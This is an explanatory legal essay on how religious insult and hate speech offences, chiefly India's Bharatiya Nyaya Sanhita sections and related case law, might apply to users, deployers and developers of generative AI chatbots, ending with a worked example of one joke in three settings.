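# How religious offence and hate speech laws apply to the outputs of generative AI

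## What the laws punish and who stands behind an AI output

Many countries restrict speech about religion, mainly through two kinds of law. One kind punishes insults to a religion, its sacred figures or its followers' feelings. The other punishes speech that stirs up hatred or violence against people because of what they believe. A fair number of countries have both. Humanists International, which campaigns for the non-religious, counts blasphemy laws in at least 89 countries, covering 57% of the world's population, in *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025). The count includes laws against "hurting religious sentiments".

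Legislators wrote these laws with preachers, pamphleteers and cartoonists in mind. Generative AI, software that creates new text, images, audio or video on request, can produce the same kinds of speech. Three parties might be legally responsible for such an output. The user types the request, or prompt, and may share the result. The deployer offers the model to the public in a product such as a chatbot. The developer trains the model and may also be the deployer.

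An early example in India involved Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users complained under the hashtag #ShameOnMetaAI that it produced jokes about the Hindu gods Ram and Vishnu. Some said it declined to joke about the Prophet Muhammad, while others posted screenshots of jokes about him. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian technology-policy outlet MediaNama, tried the same requests and found that the chatbot sometimes produced a joke and sometimes refused, though a request for openly disrespectful jokes failed. This inconsistency has a technical cause and creates much of the legal difficulty.

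### How a model produces an output

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, pictures or sound, and often filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the strength of its internal connections when its predictions are wrong. Post-training then rewards responses that people prefer and penalises others. Developers can use this stage to make the model more likely to refuse certain requests, such as those for material abusing a religious group. Training gives the model tendencies rather than a list of approved answers that anyone could inspect for blasphemy.

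Next, a deployer turns the model into a product. It writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that sets the tone, the persona and the topics to avoid, and that the user does not normally see. It may add a filter, which is separate software that scans prompts and outputs and blocks those it classes as harmful. The deployer need not have trained the model itself. One company's customer-service chatbot often runs on another company's model.

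Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call this sampling. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a deity, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 to words that begin a refusal and 0.3 to words that begin a joke. If a hundred people send the same prompt, about thirty will get a joke, and probably not the same one, because each chosen word changes the probabilities for the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Even at zero, where it always picks the most likely token, commercial services return varying answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

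So no person writes the joke, and in an ordinary chat no one reads it before the user does. A filter may check it, but the filter is also software and makes errors.

### What each party controls and can know

An AI output without an author still results from human decisions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) traces a human choice at every layer, from the goal the developer sets in training to the words of the user's prompt. The table groups these layers by party.

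| Party | What it controls | What it can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| User | The prompt, any attempt to get round safeguards, the decision to share | What he or she asked for; the exact words only once they appear |
| Deployer | Standing instructions, filters, warnings, choice of audience | The purpose of the product, its likely users, past complaints |
| Developer | Training data, training goals, built-in safeguards, terms of release | How often tests produce a given type of output; not what a particular user will receive |

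Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The manufacturer shaped the die and so chose the odds, but did not choose any single roll. Testing cannot reveal every output in advance because there are too many possible prompts. For GPT-4, which has since been withdrawn, the number of possible full-length prompts has about 640,000 digits. A company can still know a good deal about how often certain kinds of messages occur. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of messages to its service show signs of psychosis or mania. At more than 20 billion messages a week, that is about two million, but OpenAI could not have identified any of them in advance. Similarly, a developer probably knows that its model will sometimes produce religious insults, but not which outputs will contain them.

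A user who asks a chatbot an innocent question about Ram does not know that the answer will contain an insult. Once the user has read the answer, posting it is a new act, done with knowledge of what it contains. Pahwa argues in Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*, a report from March 2024, that the exchange with a chatbot is private and that the person who circulates the screenshot makes the answer public. This argument holds for a chat window. It fits less well where the deployer runs the chatbot as an automated account on a social network, as X does with Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, because the answer is public as soon as it appears.

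The same person can also hold more than one role. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download. A person who runs such a model on a private computer is both deployer and user, and can remove the safeguards. The developer has no record of this use and cannot recall the model. A deployer can also shape outputs heavily without training a model. Indian firms have offered chatbots that answer in the manner of Hindu deities, and Scroll.in relays findings by the news site Rest of World that some of these chatbots at times condoned violence. A deployer's choice to make a chatbot speak as a god bears directly on religious offence, whatever the model's developer intended.

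OpenAI's terms of service make users responsible for ensuring that content "does not violate any applicable law", as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes. The paper argues that the provider must also bear some legal responsibility, since models sometimes give dangerous answers. Terms of service govern the relationship between the company and its customer and do not bind a prosecutor.

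### Insulting a religion and stirring up hatred

Religious insult offences protect a faith or the feelings of its followers. A drawing that ridicules a prophet can be enough to commit one, even if no one who sees it comes to think worse of the believers. Hatred offences protect people. A clear example is a leaflet that urges readers to drive families of one faith out of a town.

Each of these examples falls under only one kind of law. The drawing attacks a sacred figure but threatens nobody. The leaflet may never mention a doctrine, a scripture or a god, and a court could convict its author without deciding whether it insulted anything holy. The law of England and Wales draws this line explicitly. It punishes threatening words or behaviour intended to stir up religious hatred, but a separate clause in the same part of the statute, *Hatred against persons on religious grounds or grounds of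 sexual orientation*, protects "ridicule, insult or abuse of particular religions". A joke about Ram or Muhammad that might lead to a police investigation in another country is therefore outside the hatred offence in England and Wales.

The boundary is less clear in practice. Humanists International's *General Introduction* to its yearly survey notes that some countries include bans on insult in their hate speech laws, and governments often defend laws on hurt feelings as a way to prevent communal violence. General public-order law can also reach religious offence. In February 2025 Hamit Coskun burned a Quran outside the Turkish consulate in London while shouting hostile remarks about Islam. No English statute names burning a Quran as a crime, and prosecutors charged him with religiously aggravated disorderly behaviour rather than the hatred offence. Magistrates convicted him, but the Crown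 Court acquitted him on appeal. The prosecution appealed to the High Court and lost in *Director of Public Prosecutors v Coskun* (2026), after a year of proceedings. Humanists UK's *High Court upholds acquittal for Quran burning* (2026) welcomes the outcome but warns that public-order law can still criminalise acts that cause religious offence.

### Punishment, removal and compensation

A state can respond to offensive speech without convicting anyone. In a criminal case, the state accuses a person or company, must prove each part of the offence, usually including a state of mind, and can ask for a fine or prison. In India, such a case commonly begins when police open an investigation with a first information report (FIR), which is not a finding of guilt.

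Blocking and removal orders target the material, so a court or ministry can order a platform to take down a post, or network operators to block a site, without showing that anybody meant harm. These orders work less well for a chatbot than for a post with a fixed address, because deleting one answer does not stop the model from generating a similar one for the next user. To stop all such answers, an authority has to press the deployer to change its filters or instructions, or block the service.

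In civil claims, which are between private parties, the lack of a human author has been less of an obstacle. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh's argument that a false statement by a language model can support a defamation claim. Courts have long allowed such claims over errors in the design or operation of machines, where no human meant to write the words. In one American suit, Starbuck alleged that Meta's model had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and that Meta refused to correct it. Starbuck was defending his own reputation, but a believer hurt by a joke about a deity will usually find it harder to show a comparable personal loss. This is one reason why religious offence so often becomes a police matter.

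In many countries, a company's liability for content depends on whether the law classifies it as a publisher or an intermediary. A publisher puts out its own content and is liable for it. An intermediary, such as a social network or a telecom operator, receives, stores or sends material for someone else. A safe harbour rule shields an intermediary from liability for other people's content if it meets certain conditions. Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* explains that in India these conditions include that the platform neither initiates nor selects the content.

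A chatbot does not fit easily into either class. The user starts the exchange, but the company's system produces the words, so it is hard to describe the company as passing on someone else's message. The law firm Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) calls it doubtful that the Indian definition of an intermediary covers models that generate data from prompts. An opinion column, ThePrint's *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, says Grok fits neither class because the user and the system create the answer together. The column still favours some protection for companies whose safeguards a skilled user has deliberately defeated. India's government has not settled the point, and its policy summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), says there is "insufficient clarity" about how liability divides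 among developers, deployers and end-users.

### Offences written for a human speaker

Classification matters most to companies, but prosecutors face a deeper problem because the offences assume a speaker who chose the words and had a purpose in saying them. The English hatred offence requires an intention to stir up hatred, and India's main insult offence requires deliberate and malicious intention, though not every country's insult law requires as much. Criminal lawyers commonly rank states of mind from purpose, the highest, through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. The higher the state of mind an offence requires, the fewer people behind an AI output it can reach.

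A user who asks for a vile insult to a religion, gets it and posts it has acted much like any other speaker, using the model as a writing tool. Responsibility is almost as clear when a deployer instructs its chatbot to mock a faith. The Meta AI jokes are a harder case because, on a charitable reading, the user wanted to laugh, Meta wanted a helpful assistant, and nobody intended the words that offended believers.

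Some scholars would fill this gap with indirect intent, which means knowing that a result will almost certainly follow without aiming at it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a proposal of this kind for developers by the researcher Hal Ashton. It also gives the main reason for caution, which is that a designer may intend a reasonably foreseeable outcome neither directly nor indirectly. Treating every foreseeable output as intended would erase the distinction between carelessness and malice. Hilbert is more willing to hold companies responsible for what they could foresee, but the argument rests mostly on American civil law, where negligence can be enough, and does not carry over easily to a crime that requires a wish to wound.

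Four kinds of evidence bear on how far these laws reach. Statutes and rulings establish what is punishable and how judges have interpreted the wording, but most of them predate generative AI. Scholars, law firms and columnists have argued about how the old wording might extend to it, but their arguments bind no court, and some of these writers advise the companies concerned. Complaints, FIRs and blocking orders show whom people blame and whom the authorities pursue. They cannot establish guilt, and they are a poor guide to frequency. As Hilbert remarks of AI harms in general, no system tracks them, so reported cases are a minimum. Researchers can measure frequency by sending the same prompts to a model many times and counting the insults, threats and refusals. The repetition is necessary because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, and a single screenshot proves only that an answer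 was possible. The counts apply to the version tested, and a court would still have to decide whether any of the outputs broke a law.

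## India's offences of religious insult and communal enmity

The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 (BNS) replaced the Indian Penal Code (IPC) in July 2024, and four of its sections directly concern speech about religion. Section 299 punishes religious insult, section 196 enmity between communities, section 302 words aimed at an individual believer, and section 353 rumours and false reports. Parliament copied most of the old wording, so rulings on the IPC sections still guide how the new ones are interpreted. The IPC still applies to acts committed before the BNS took effect.

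### What a prosecutor must prove

The table follows the official text on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes. It also gives the old IPC section numbers because nearly all the important rulings use them.

| Section | Act | State of mind | Harm | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 (IPC 295A) | Insulting, or trying to insult, the religion or beliefs of a class of Indian citizens | Deliberate and malicious intention of outraging that class's religious feelings | None need follow | 3 years in prison, a fine, or both |
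| 196 (IPC 153A) | Promoting, or trying to promote, enmity, hatred or ill-will between communities; or any act that damages harmony between them | None in the text; courts require intention | For promoting enmity, none need follow; for other acts, an actual or likely public disturbance | 3 years, a fine, or both; 5 years and a fine if in a place of worship |
| 302 (IPC 298) | Speaking or making a sound in a person's hearing, or making a gesture or placing an object in that person's sight | Deliberate intention of wounding that person's religious feelings | None need follow | 1 year, a fine, or both |
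| 353(1) (IPC 505(1)) | Making, publishing or circulating a statement, false information, rumour or report | Intent to cause the harm, or a likelihood that it will result | Mutiny; public alarm that may lead to crime; crimes by one community against another | 3 years, a fine, or both |
| 353(2) (IPC 505(2)) | Making, publishing or circulating false information, rumour or alarming news | Intent to create enmity, or a likelihood that it will result | Enmity, hatred or ill-will between communities, intended or likely | 3 years, a fine, or both; 5 years and a fine if in a place of worship |

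Section 299 sets a high bar for state of mind. The prosecutor must show that the accused intended to outrage believers and acted with malice. On the wording, negligence is not enough, and neither is knowing that believers would probably take offence. This appears to be a deliberate choice, because under the neighbouring section 298, on damaging or defiling a place of worship or a sacred object, it is enough that the accused either intended an insult or knew that believers were likely to see one. The bar for harm in section 299 is low, since an attempt is enough for a conviction.

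Section 353, as written, is easier to satisfy because it treats a likelihood of enmity as an alternative to intent. It could therefore cover a person who forwarded an inflammatory rumour without wishing anyone ill. It is also the only one of the four sections with an exception, which applies to a person who had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true and passed it on in good faith, without any of the listed intentions. Sections 299, 196 and 302 contain no exception for truth, art or scholarship, so a novelist or historian has to rely on the absence of the required intention.

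Sections 196, 299 and 353 now mention electronic means. The change is smaller than it looks, because the IPC versions of sections 196 and 299 already covered words, signs and visible representations "or otherwise", and police had applied them to broadcasts and posts for years. Section 302 does not mention electronic means and still describes a face-to-face encounter, with a word in someone's hearing or an object in someone's sight.

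The Supreme Court set two further limits in *Bilal Ahmad Kaloo* (1997). It held that the rumour offence in section 505(2), now 353(2), requires publication, while the enmity offence does not. It also held that both offences must involve at least two communities, so stirring up the feelings of one group without reference to another falls under neither.

### The failed prosecution behind section 295A

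The colonial legislature added the insult offence, section 295A, in 1927 because a prosecution for enmity had failed. In the 1920s a publisher named Rajpal brought out *Rangila Rasul*, a pamphlet about the private life of the Prophet Muhammad, and prosecutors charged him under section 153A, the enmity offence. *Tracing Blasphemy*, an article by Bandyopadhyay, Mitra and Avadhanam comparing Indian and American law, recounts that the court acquitted him because the pamphlet had not caused enmity between religious groups. It had insulted the founder of a religion, which no offence in the code covered.

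The article places Rajpal's murder by a young Muslim, Ilm-ud-din, before the new law and treats it as one of the law's causes. The murder took place in 1929, when the section had been in force for about two years. The order matters a little for the argument that punishing insults keeps the peace, because the killing happened even though the legislature had already created the offence. However, the new section could not apply retroactively to a pamphlet already in print.

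### How the courts narrowed the insult offence

The leading case on section 295A concerned Ramji Lal Modi, the editor of a monthly magazine devoted to cow protection. The state government ordered a prosecution over an article he published in November 1952. The trial judge acquitted Modi of promoting enmity but convicted him under section 295A. The High Court agreed that the article's purpose was to outrage Muslims, but cut the sentence from 18 months to 12. Modi then asked the Supreme Court to declare the section unconstitutional.

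India's constitution guarantees freedom of speech but allows reasonable restrictions "in the interests of" public order, among other grounds. In *Ramji Lal Modi vs The State Of U.P* (1957), Modi's lawyers argued that section 295A of the Indian Penal Code went further than public order could justify, because many insults to religion do not lead to disorder, and that the whole section was therefore invalid. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India rejected this argument for two reasons. First, "in the interests of" public order is wider than "for the maintenance of" public order, so Parliament may punish conduct that tends to cause disorder, even if in some cases no disorder follows. Second, the section punishes only the aggravated form of insult, which is deliberate and malicious, and not insults offered "unwittingly or carelessly".

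The judges reasoned that an insult of this aggravated kind has a calculated tendency to disrupt public order. Requiring malice protects careless speakers, but it also means that a prosecutor who proves malice need not prove any risk of disorder in the particular case. The judgment offers no evidence that malicious insults lead to riots more often than careless ones, and a careless remark at a tense festival may well be more dangerous than a malicious pamphlet with few readers.

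Later rulings on other laws have required a closer link between speech and disorder. In 1960 the Supreme Court of India held that a reasonable restriction on speech must have a "proximate relationship" to public order, not a remote or hypothetical one. In the film censorship case *S. Rangarajan* (1989), the court compared punishable speech to a "spark in a powder keg". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite this comparison and argue that the 1957 reasoning no longer holds after these rulings.

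In the best-known case in this line, *Shreya Singhal* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which punished online messages that were "grossly offensive" or caused annoyance or inconvenience. The judges found these terms too vague because neither users nor police could tell in advance what they covered. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Free Speech Under the Indian Information Technology Act* singles out a second reason, that the state may not punish advocacy of an idea, however unpopular, until it becomes incitement.

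Even after *Shreya Singhal*, a prosecutor who can prove a malicious insult under section 299 need not show that it incited anyone. Two judges decided that case, and they had no power to overrule the five-judge bench that ruled in 1957. Section 299 also requires malice, which section 66A did not. The 1957 ruling therefore still binds every trial court in India.

The malice requirement can stop a prosecution, as the case of the cricketer Mahendra Singh Dhoni shows. In 2013 a business magazine put Dhoni on its cover as the god Vishnu, holding a soft drink, a bag of crisps and other products he advertised, with the caption "God of Big Deals". A leader of the Vishwa Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation, complained to a court in Andhra Pradesh. The Supreme Court of India repeated the test of 1957 and stopped the case in *Mahendra Singh Dhoni Vs Yerraguntla Shyamsundar* (2017), according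 to SCC Online's *Complaint against MS Dhoni for allegedly hurting religious sentiments quashed* (2017). The cover made fun of a sportsman's endorsements, and nothing in the complaint suggested an intent to outrage Hindus. Many jokes about gods, whether from a person or a chatbot, are closer to this cover than to Modi's article.

### Intention and the reasonable listener

The courts have read a requirement of intention into the enmity offence because its text contains none. The main case concerns a scholarly book, *Shivaji: Hindu King in Islamic India*, by the American professor James Laine. Oxford University Press printed 803 copies in India in 2003. After four historians objected to one passage, the publisher apologised and withdrew the book. In January 2004 a mob of more than a hundred people ransacked a research institute in Pune where Laine had worked, destroying 18,000 books and 30,000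 manuscripts. Four days later police registered an FIR naming the author, the publisher and the printer.

Justice Panta (2007), in *Manzar Sayeed Khan vs State Of Maharashtra & Anr*, wrote for the Supreme Court that the intention to promote enmity is the core of the offence, and that the prosecution must present some evidence of it from the start. A court must judge intention mainly from the work's language and the circumstances of its publication. It must read the work as a whole and may not rely on isolated strong sentences. Laine had written as a scholar, so the court barred the state from proceeding.

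In one passage of the judgment, Panta called the intention to cause disorder or incite violence indispensable, although the section refers only to disharmony, enmity, hatred and ill-will. If trial courts applied that passage literally, section 196 would be narrower than section 299, and a speaker who spread hatred without calling for violence could escape liability under both.

Panta also restated an older test for the effect of words. A judge must ask how they would affect "reasonable, strong-minded, firm and courageous men" and disregard people who see danger in every hostile opinion, so that the most easily offended do not decide what others may say. The phrase comes from a 1947 ruling, and the Supreme Court used it in 1988 to protect *Tamas*, a television serial about communal violence. The test suits the enmity offence better than the insult offence, which depends on whether the speaker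 meant to outrage, even if a firm-minded person would take the words calmly.

The Supreme Court of India (2020) gave more weight to who was speaking. The television anchor Amish Devgan had used an abusive term on air for Moinuddin Chishti, a Sufi saint whose shrine at Ajmer draws both Muslims and Hindus. Complaints in several places led to first information reports (FIRs) against him. Devgan told the court that the word was a slip of the tongue and that an apology was broadcast the same day. He also argued that several FIRs over one incident amounted to harassment and chilled free speech. The judges refused to quash the FIRs, but they moved them to a single police station at Ajmer and protected Devgan from arrest as long as he cooperated with the investigation.

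Their judgment treats the speaker's identity and influence, the content, the audience and the occasion as parts of one assessment. A famous broadcaster reaches more people and carries more authority than an anonymous user, and so has a greater duty of care. The outcome is harder to reconcile with that in Dhoni's case. Both men denied any wish to offend, but the court could see from the cover itself that malice was absent in Dhoni's case, while it left the question to investigators in Devgan's. A speaker who denies intent to offend therefore cannot count on the case ending early, particularly if the words are abusive on their face.

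### From complaint to trial

These rulings describe who should be convicted, and most came years after the complaint. The earlier stages of a case follow the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023 (BNSS), India's code of criminal procedure, which separates cognizable from non-cognizable offences. *BNS Section 299*, an entry in Devgan.in's online guide to the penal code, lists the insult offence as cognizable, so police may investigate and arrest without a magistrate's order. *BNS Section 302*, in the same guide, lists the Section 302 offence as non-cognizable and bailable, so police need a magistrate's permission to investigate and the accused has a right to bail.

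If a complaint discloses a cognizable offence, the police must register an FIR. This rule works badly for speech cases, because almost any angry complaint can allege malice. For offences that carry from three years to less than seven years in prison, the BNSS now lets police first hold a preliminary inquiry of up to 14 days, with a senior officer's permission, to see whether there is a case at all. Sections 196 and 299 fall just inside that range.

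The Supreme Court strengthened the filter somewhat in *Imran Pratapgarhi v State of Gujarat* (March 2025). Pratapgarhi, an opposition member of parliament, had posted a video with a poem in the background, and police in Gujarat registered an FIR under several sections, including 196, 299 and 302. The court quashed the FIR. It said that a preliminary inquiry is always appropriate where a complaint concerns speech and the penalty falls in this range. It also said that an officer must read or hear the words before deciding that they disclose an offence, and must judge their effect by the standard of a firm and courageous listener. In the Laine case, police had registered the FIR three days before they asked the publisher for a copy of the book.

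A complainant whom the police turn away can ask a magistrate to order an FIR, as happened in the case behind the Delhi High Court's *Amita Sachdeva versus State of NCT of Delhi & Ors* (2025). In December 2024, Sachdeva saw paintings of Hindu deities at an exhibition at the Delhi Art Gallery. They were by Maqbool Fida Husain, one of India's most famous modern artists, who died in 2011. She found them insulting and complained to the police. When they did not register an FIR, she applied to a magistrate. The police reported that the gallery had shown original works in a private space, without malicious intent, and that they saw no cognizable offence.

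The magistrate refused to order an FIR in January 2025. The court already had the paintings, the security footage and the gallery's admission that it had displayed the works, so the police had nothing left to find. The magistrate instead treated the case as a private complaint, in which Sachdeva would present her own evidence, and called on the gallery and its directors to respond. A sessions judge upheld this approach in August, and the High Court did so in September. The High Court called the request for police help a "fishing and roving inquiry" and left the question of intent for trial.

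Under its order, only someone who came across the material and personally took offence can complain, and nobody can complain on behalf of a whole community. Other High Courts need not follow this rule. It would exclude few people online, where anyone can come across an image by opening a link.

Under section 217 of the BNSS, no court may take up a case under section 196, 299 or 353(1) without prior approval, called sanction, from the central or a state government. For section 353(2), a district magistrate may also give sanction. Section 302 requires none. Lack of sanction can end a case. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite a 1950s complaint against the rationalist campaigner E. V. Ramaswami, who had broken a clay idol of Ganesha. The charge under section 295A failed for this reason.

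The sanction requirement protects people from private vendettas in court, but police can investigate, search and arrest before any government has considered whether the case deserves a trial. It also leaves the decision to politicians. In Modi's case, the state government had itself ordered the prosecution, so its approval was not an independent check.

Speakers who would eventually win suffer most of the harm between complaint and trial. Police arrested a partner in the Delhi press that had printed Laine's book, and a magistrate allowed them to hold the partner for six days for transfer to Pune. The case ended more than three years later. Scroll.in reported that the court in Andhra Pradesh had issued a non-bailable warrant against Dhoni, which orders police to arrest the person and bring him to court. Dhoni could afford good lawyers, and the Supreme Court stopped the case about four years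 after the cover appeared. In the Husain case, police registered no FIR and arrested no one, but they had taken custody of the paintings by the time the magistrate ruled and still held them when the High Court dismissed the petition nearly eight months later.

### The Karnataka and Telangana bills

Two southern states have tried to add stricter laws of their own. Karnataka's legislature passed a hate speech bill in December 2025, and the Telangana government introduced a very similar one on 29 March 2026. PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit that analyses legislation for Indian lawmakers, gives the fullest account in its briefing *The Telangana Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill, 2026*.

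The bills define hate speech in the same way, as any expression in public view that a person makes, publishes or circulates with the intention of causing injury, disharmony, or feelings of enmity, hatred or ill-will, in order to serve a "prejudicial interest". A prejudicial interest is bias on a listed ground, such as religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation, language or disability. Communicating hate speech is a "hate crime". The target may be a group or one person, living or dead. Including the dead could extend the offence to abuse of a historical saint or prophet, so a law framed as a hatred offence might also cover some religious insults. "Injury" is also broad, because the bills borrow its meaning from the BNS, where it includes harm to reputation.

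Under the Telangana bill, a first offence carries one to seven years in prison and a fine of 50,000 rupees. A later offence carries two to ten years and a fine of 100,000 rupees. The comparable BNS offences have no minimum sentence and generally a maximum of three years. All offences in the bill are cognizable and non-bailable. If an organisation commits one, the people in charge are also liable unless they prove that they did not know about it or that they took proper care to prevent it. An AI company would have to study that clause closely, since the BNS speech sections have no equivalent.

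Telangana's bill also allows preventive action against "repeat offenders", defined as people charged at least once before, whether or not a court convicted them. Karnataka's requires no earlier charge, only information that an offence is likely. Unlike the BNS sections, the Telangana bill exempts material whose publication is justified as being for the public good, for instance as science, literature, art or learning.

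The most serious legal objection is to the removal power, which would let a state officer order any service provider, intermediary or person to block or delete hate crime material. PRS points out that the constitution reserves telecommunications, broadcasting and similar forms of communication to Parliament, so a state legislature may have no competence to create such a power. Parliament has already given the central government a blocking power under the Information Technology Act, with written reasons and a review committee of senior officials. The Telangana bill provides for neither, and it sets no minimum rank for the officer. As a way around the constitutional problem, PRS mentions Tamil Nadu's online gambling law, under which a state authority can recommend that the state ask the central government to block a service.

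The objection does not apply to the new offences themselves, because both Parliament and the states may legislate on criminal law. But a state law that conflicts with a central one needs the President's assent to prevail. Karnataka's governor reserved the bill for the President. By May 2026 the Union Home Ministry had advised that the BNS and other laws already covered most of what the bill addressed, and that a separate state law could lead to duplication and uneven rules. Telangana's bill went to a select committee of the state assembly. In mid-2026 neither bill was in force. A third draft, from Odisha's law commission, had somewhat lower penalties and was still a recommendation.

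The Supreme Court gave the Home Ministry's argument some support in 2014, when it observed that better use of existing laws would deal with much of the problem and doubted that anyone could confine a hate speech ban to a "manageable standard". In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the central government on legal reform, warned against overbroad restrictions but proposed two new offences. One was for inciting hatred and the other was for gravely threatening or derogatory words that cause fear or provoke violence, but Parliament left both out of the BNS.

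### Arguments for and against the offences

Supporters defend the existing offences mainly as a way to keep the peace. Malik (2025), in *Balancing Faith and Public Order*, a newspaper commentary on the new code, argues that religion is so important to people that deliberate insults can disturb harmony between communities. The judges of 1957 made a constitutional version of this argument. They reasoned that the framers plainly thought religion and disorder could be connected, because India's guarantee of religious freedom is itself subject to public order. The attack on the Pune institute shows that offended crowds do real damage, but it supports the case against the offences equally well. The crowd attacked after the publisher had withdrawn the book, and the police then opened a case against the people who had written and printed it.

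A second argument is that prosecution assures minorities that the state will not leave them to answer abuse on their own. In Modi's case, as in the dispute over *Rangila Rasul*, the speaker attacked the faith of Muslims, who are a minority in India today. But section 299 protects "any class of citizens", including the majority. Husain was a Muslim painter, and the complaint against the gallery came from a Hindu who said the paintings had hurt millions of others. Whether the section protects minorities or is used against them depends largely on who complains and which complaints the local police choose to pursue.

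Bandyopadhyay and colleagues criticise the insult offence as vague. The code does not define "class of citizens", and they give the example of a section 295A complaint about an interview that had called Marwaris, a regional and ethnic community whose members follow different religions, enemies of India. A High Court quashed the complaint, and the Supreme Court saw no need to decide whether Marwaris could be such a class. They think "public order" is just as vague and lets an official treat hurt feelings as a threat to the peace. They cite the arrests of the comedians Kiku Sharda and Munawar Faruqui and the complaints against streaming series such as *Tandav* as evidence that section 295A is now used for censorship.

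These are well-known controversies, chosen for the article because they are troubling, so they can't be used to estimate how often police misuse the section or how often it stops a genuine provocation. They do show that a person can be jailed over a joke that might never lead to a conviction. Vagueness is also a weaker complaint about section 299 than it was about section 66A, since a court that applies the malice requirement strictly can acquit without deciding what a "class" is. But malice has to be proved with evidence, and a police officer facing an angry crowd outside the station has little reason to wait for that evidence before making an arrest.

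## Applying the Indian offences to users, deployers and developers

No Indian court appears to have decided whether anyone commits a religious insult or hatred offence when a model composes the words. Mondaq's *AI in the religious sphere*, a legal commentary, asks whether AI-made text or images can be "deliberate and malicious" under section 299. For now, the answer has to come from the wording of the statute and from rulings on other subjects. In a chapter for *That Violates My Policies*, a study led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), Sangeeta Mahapatra explains that India has no dedicated AI law, so the authorities apply older speech laws. Mahapatra contrasts the heavy-handed use of these laws with the government's light touch towards the AI industry.

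The closest ruling comes from a civil case in which IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, complained that ChatGPT left its listings out of answers while linking to other platforms. A judge of the Calcutta High Court refused an interim order on 20 May 2026. According to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?*, he took the provisional view that ChatGPT is not an intermediary but an "originator", the Information Technology Act's term for a person who sends or generates an electronic message. He called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it to be decided at trial after expert evidence. If his view stands, a prosecutor could cite it to argue that the company produced the words. It would not help prove malice, and a criminal court interpreting the BNS would not have to follow it.

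### One joke, three versions

Suppose a user in India asks a chatbot for a joke about a Hindu god and gets a crude one. In version (a), the user reads it alone. In version (b), the user posts it publicly, tags a local temple committee and adds a caption that taunts the worshippers. In version (c), the chatbot runs as an account on a social network, so its reply is public from the start. In all three, the deployer and the developer are companies that wanted a helpful general-purpose assistant and gave it no instructions about religion.

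The table applies section 299 to each party. A result is "firm" if it follows from the statute's wording or a Supreme Court ruling, "probable" if it requires a short inference beyond them, and "open" if a court could decide it either way.

| Version and party | Expression and communication | Malicious intent | Likely disorder (not required) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) User | Typed a request; nobody else saw the answer | Very hard to infer | None | No offence (probable) |
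| (a) Deployer | Sent the words to one person, who had asked for them | None | None | No offence (firm) |
| (a) Developer | Supplied the model | None | None | No offence (firm) |
| (b) User | Posted the joke and the caption | The caption is evidence of it | Possible | Offence if the court finds malice (firm) |
| (b) Deployer | Supplied the joke but did not post it | None | Possible, through the user's act | No offence (firm) |
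| (b) Developer | Supplied the model | None | Possible, through the user's act | No offence (firm) |
| (c) User | Set off a public reply | Depends on the prompt | Possible | Open |
| (c) Deployer | Posted the joke from its own account | None, unless an employee had it | Possible | No offence (probable) |
| (c) Developer | Supplied the model | None | Possible | No offence (firm) |

In version (a), a prosecutor could argue that the user breaches section 299 just by typing an insult, because the section does not contain the word "publish". But the offence requires an intention to outrage a class of believers, which is hard to show when someone jokes in private with software that cannot take offence. Section 302 does not apply because no one else is within sight or hearing.

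The deployer, unlike the user, has communicated with another person. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, an early study of American law, that an answer to a single user counts as publication in a defamation claim. The same reasoning could apply in India, so the privacy of the chat may not protect a deployer. The deployer's better defence is that nobody at the company meant to insult anyone.

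In version (b), posting is the user's own act. A man who copies an insult out of a book and pins it to a temple door cannot defend himself by saying that somebody else wrote it, and it should make no difference if a machine wrote it. The audience does not have to be large either. NDTV reports that the Bombay High Court refused to quash a case over a WhatsApp status, which only the poster's contacts would normally see. The judges said that people use a status to convey something to their contacts.

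Findings of malice are harder to predict. The Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed an FIR against a woman who had dressed her dog as the god Krishna for a festival and used the photograph as her WhatsApp status. Bar and Bench's *Dressing up pet dog as Lord Krishna out of love and devotion* reports the court's view that "subjective hypersensitivity" cannot be the basis of criminal liability. In June 2026 the same court quashed an FIR against the actor Rajkumar Rao over a film poster. According to *No Malicious Intention* (Chishti, 2026), the court held that depicting a deity in a creative work is not a crime without deliberate and malicious intent.

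The joke without its caption would be close to these cases. The caption sets it apart because the user singled out the people most likely to be hurt and told them the joke was meant to hurt them. The chat log may be even better evidence of intent, since a user who asked for "something that will make the devotees furious" has recorded a purpose that prosecutors in speech cases usually have to infer. A request for a gentle joke for a school play would help the defence.

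Some courts apply the malice requirement less carefully. ThePrint cites legal experts who say that police and judges have stretched the offence to cover comedy, food practices and online speech. In one pending case with 14 accused, a judge granting bail said the alleged act "could rightly be said to hurt religious sentiments". But Section 299 requires an intention to outrage, which hurt feelings do not prove.

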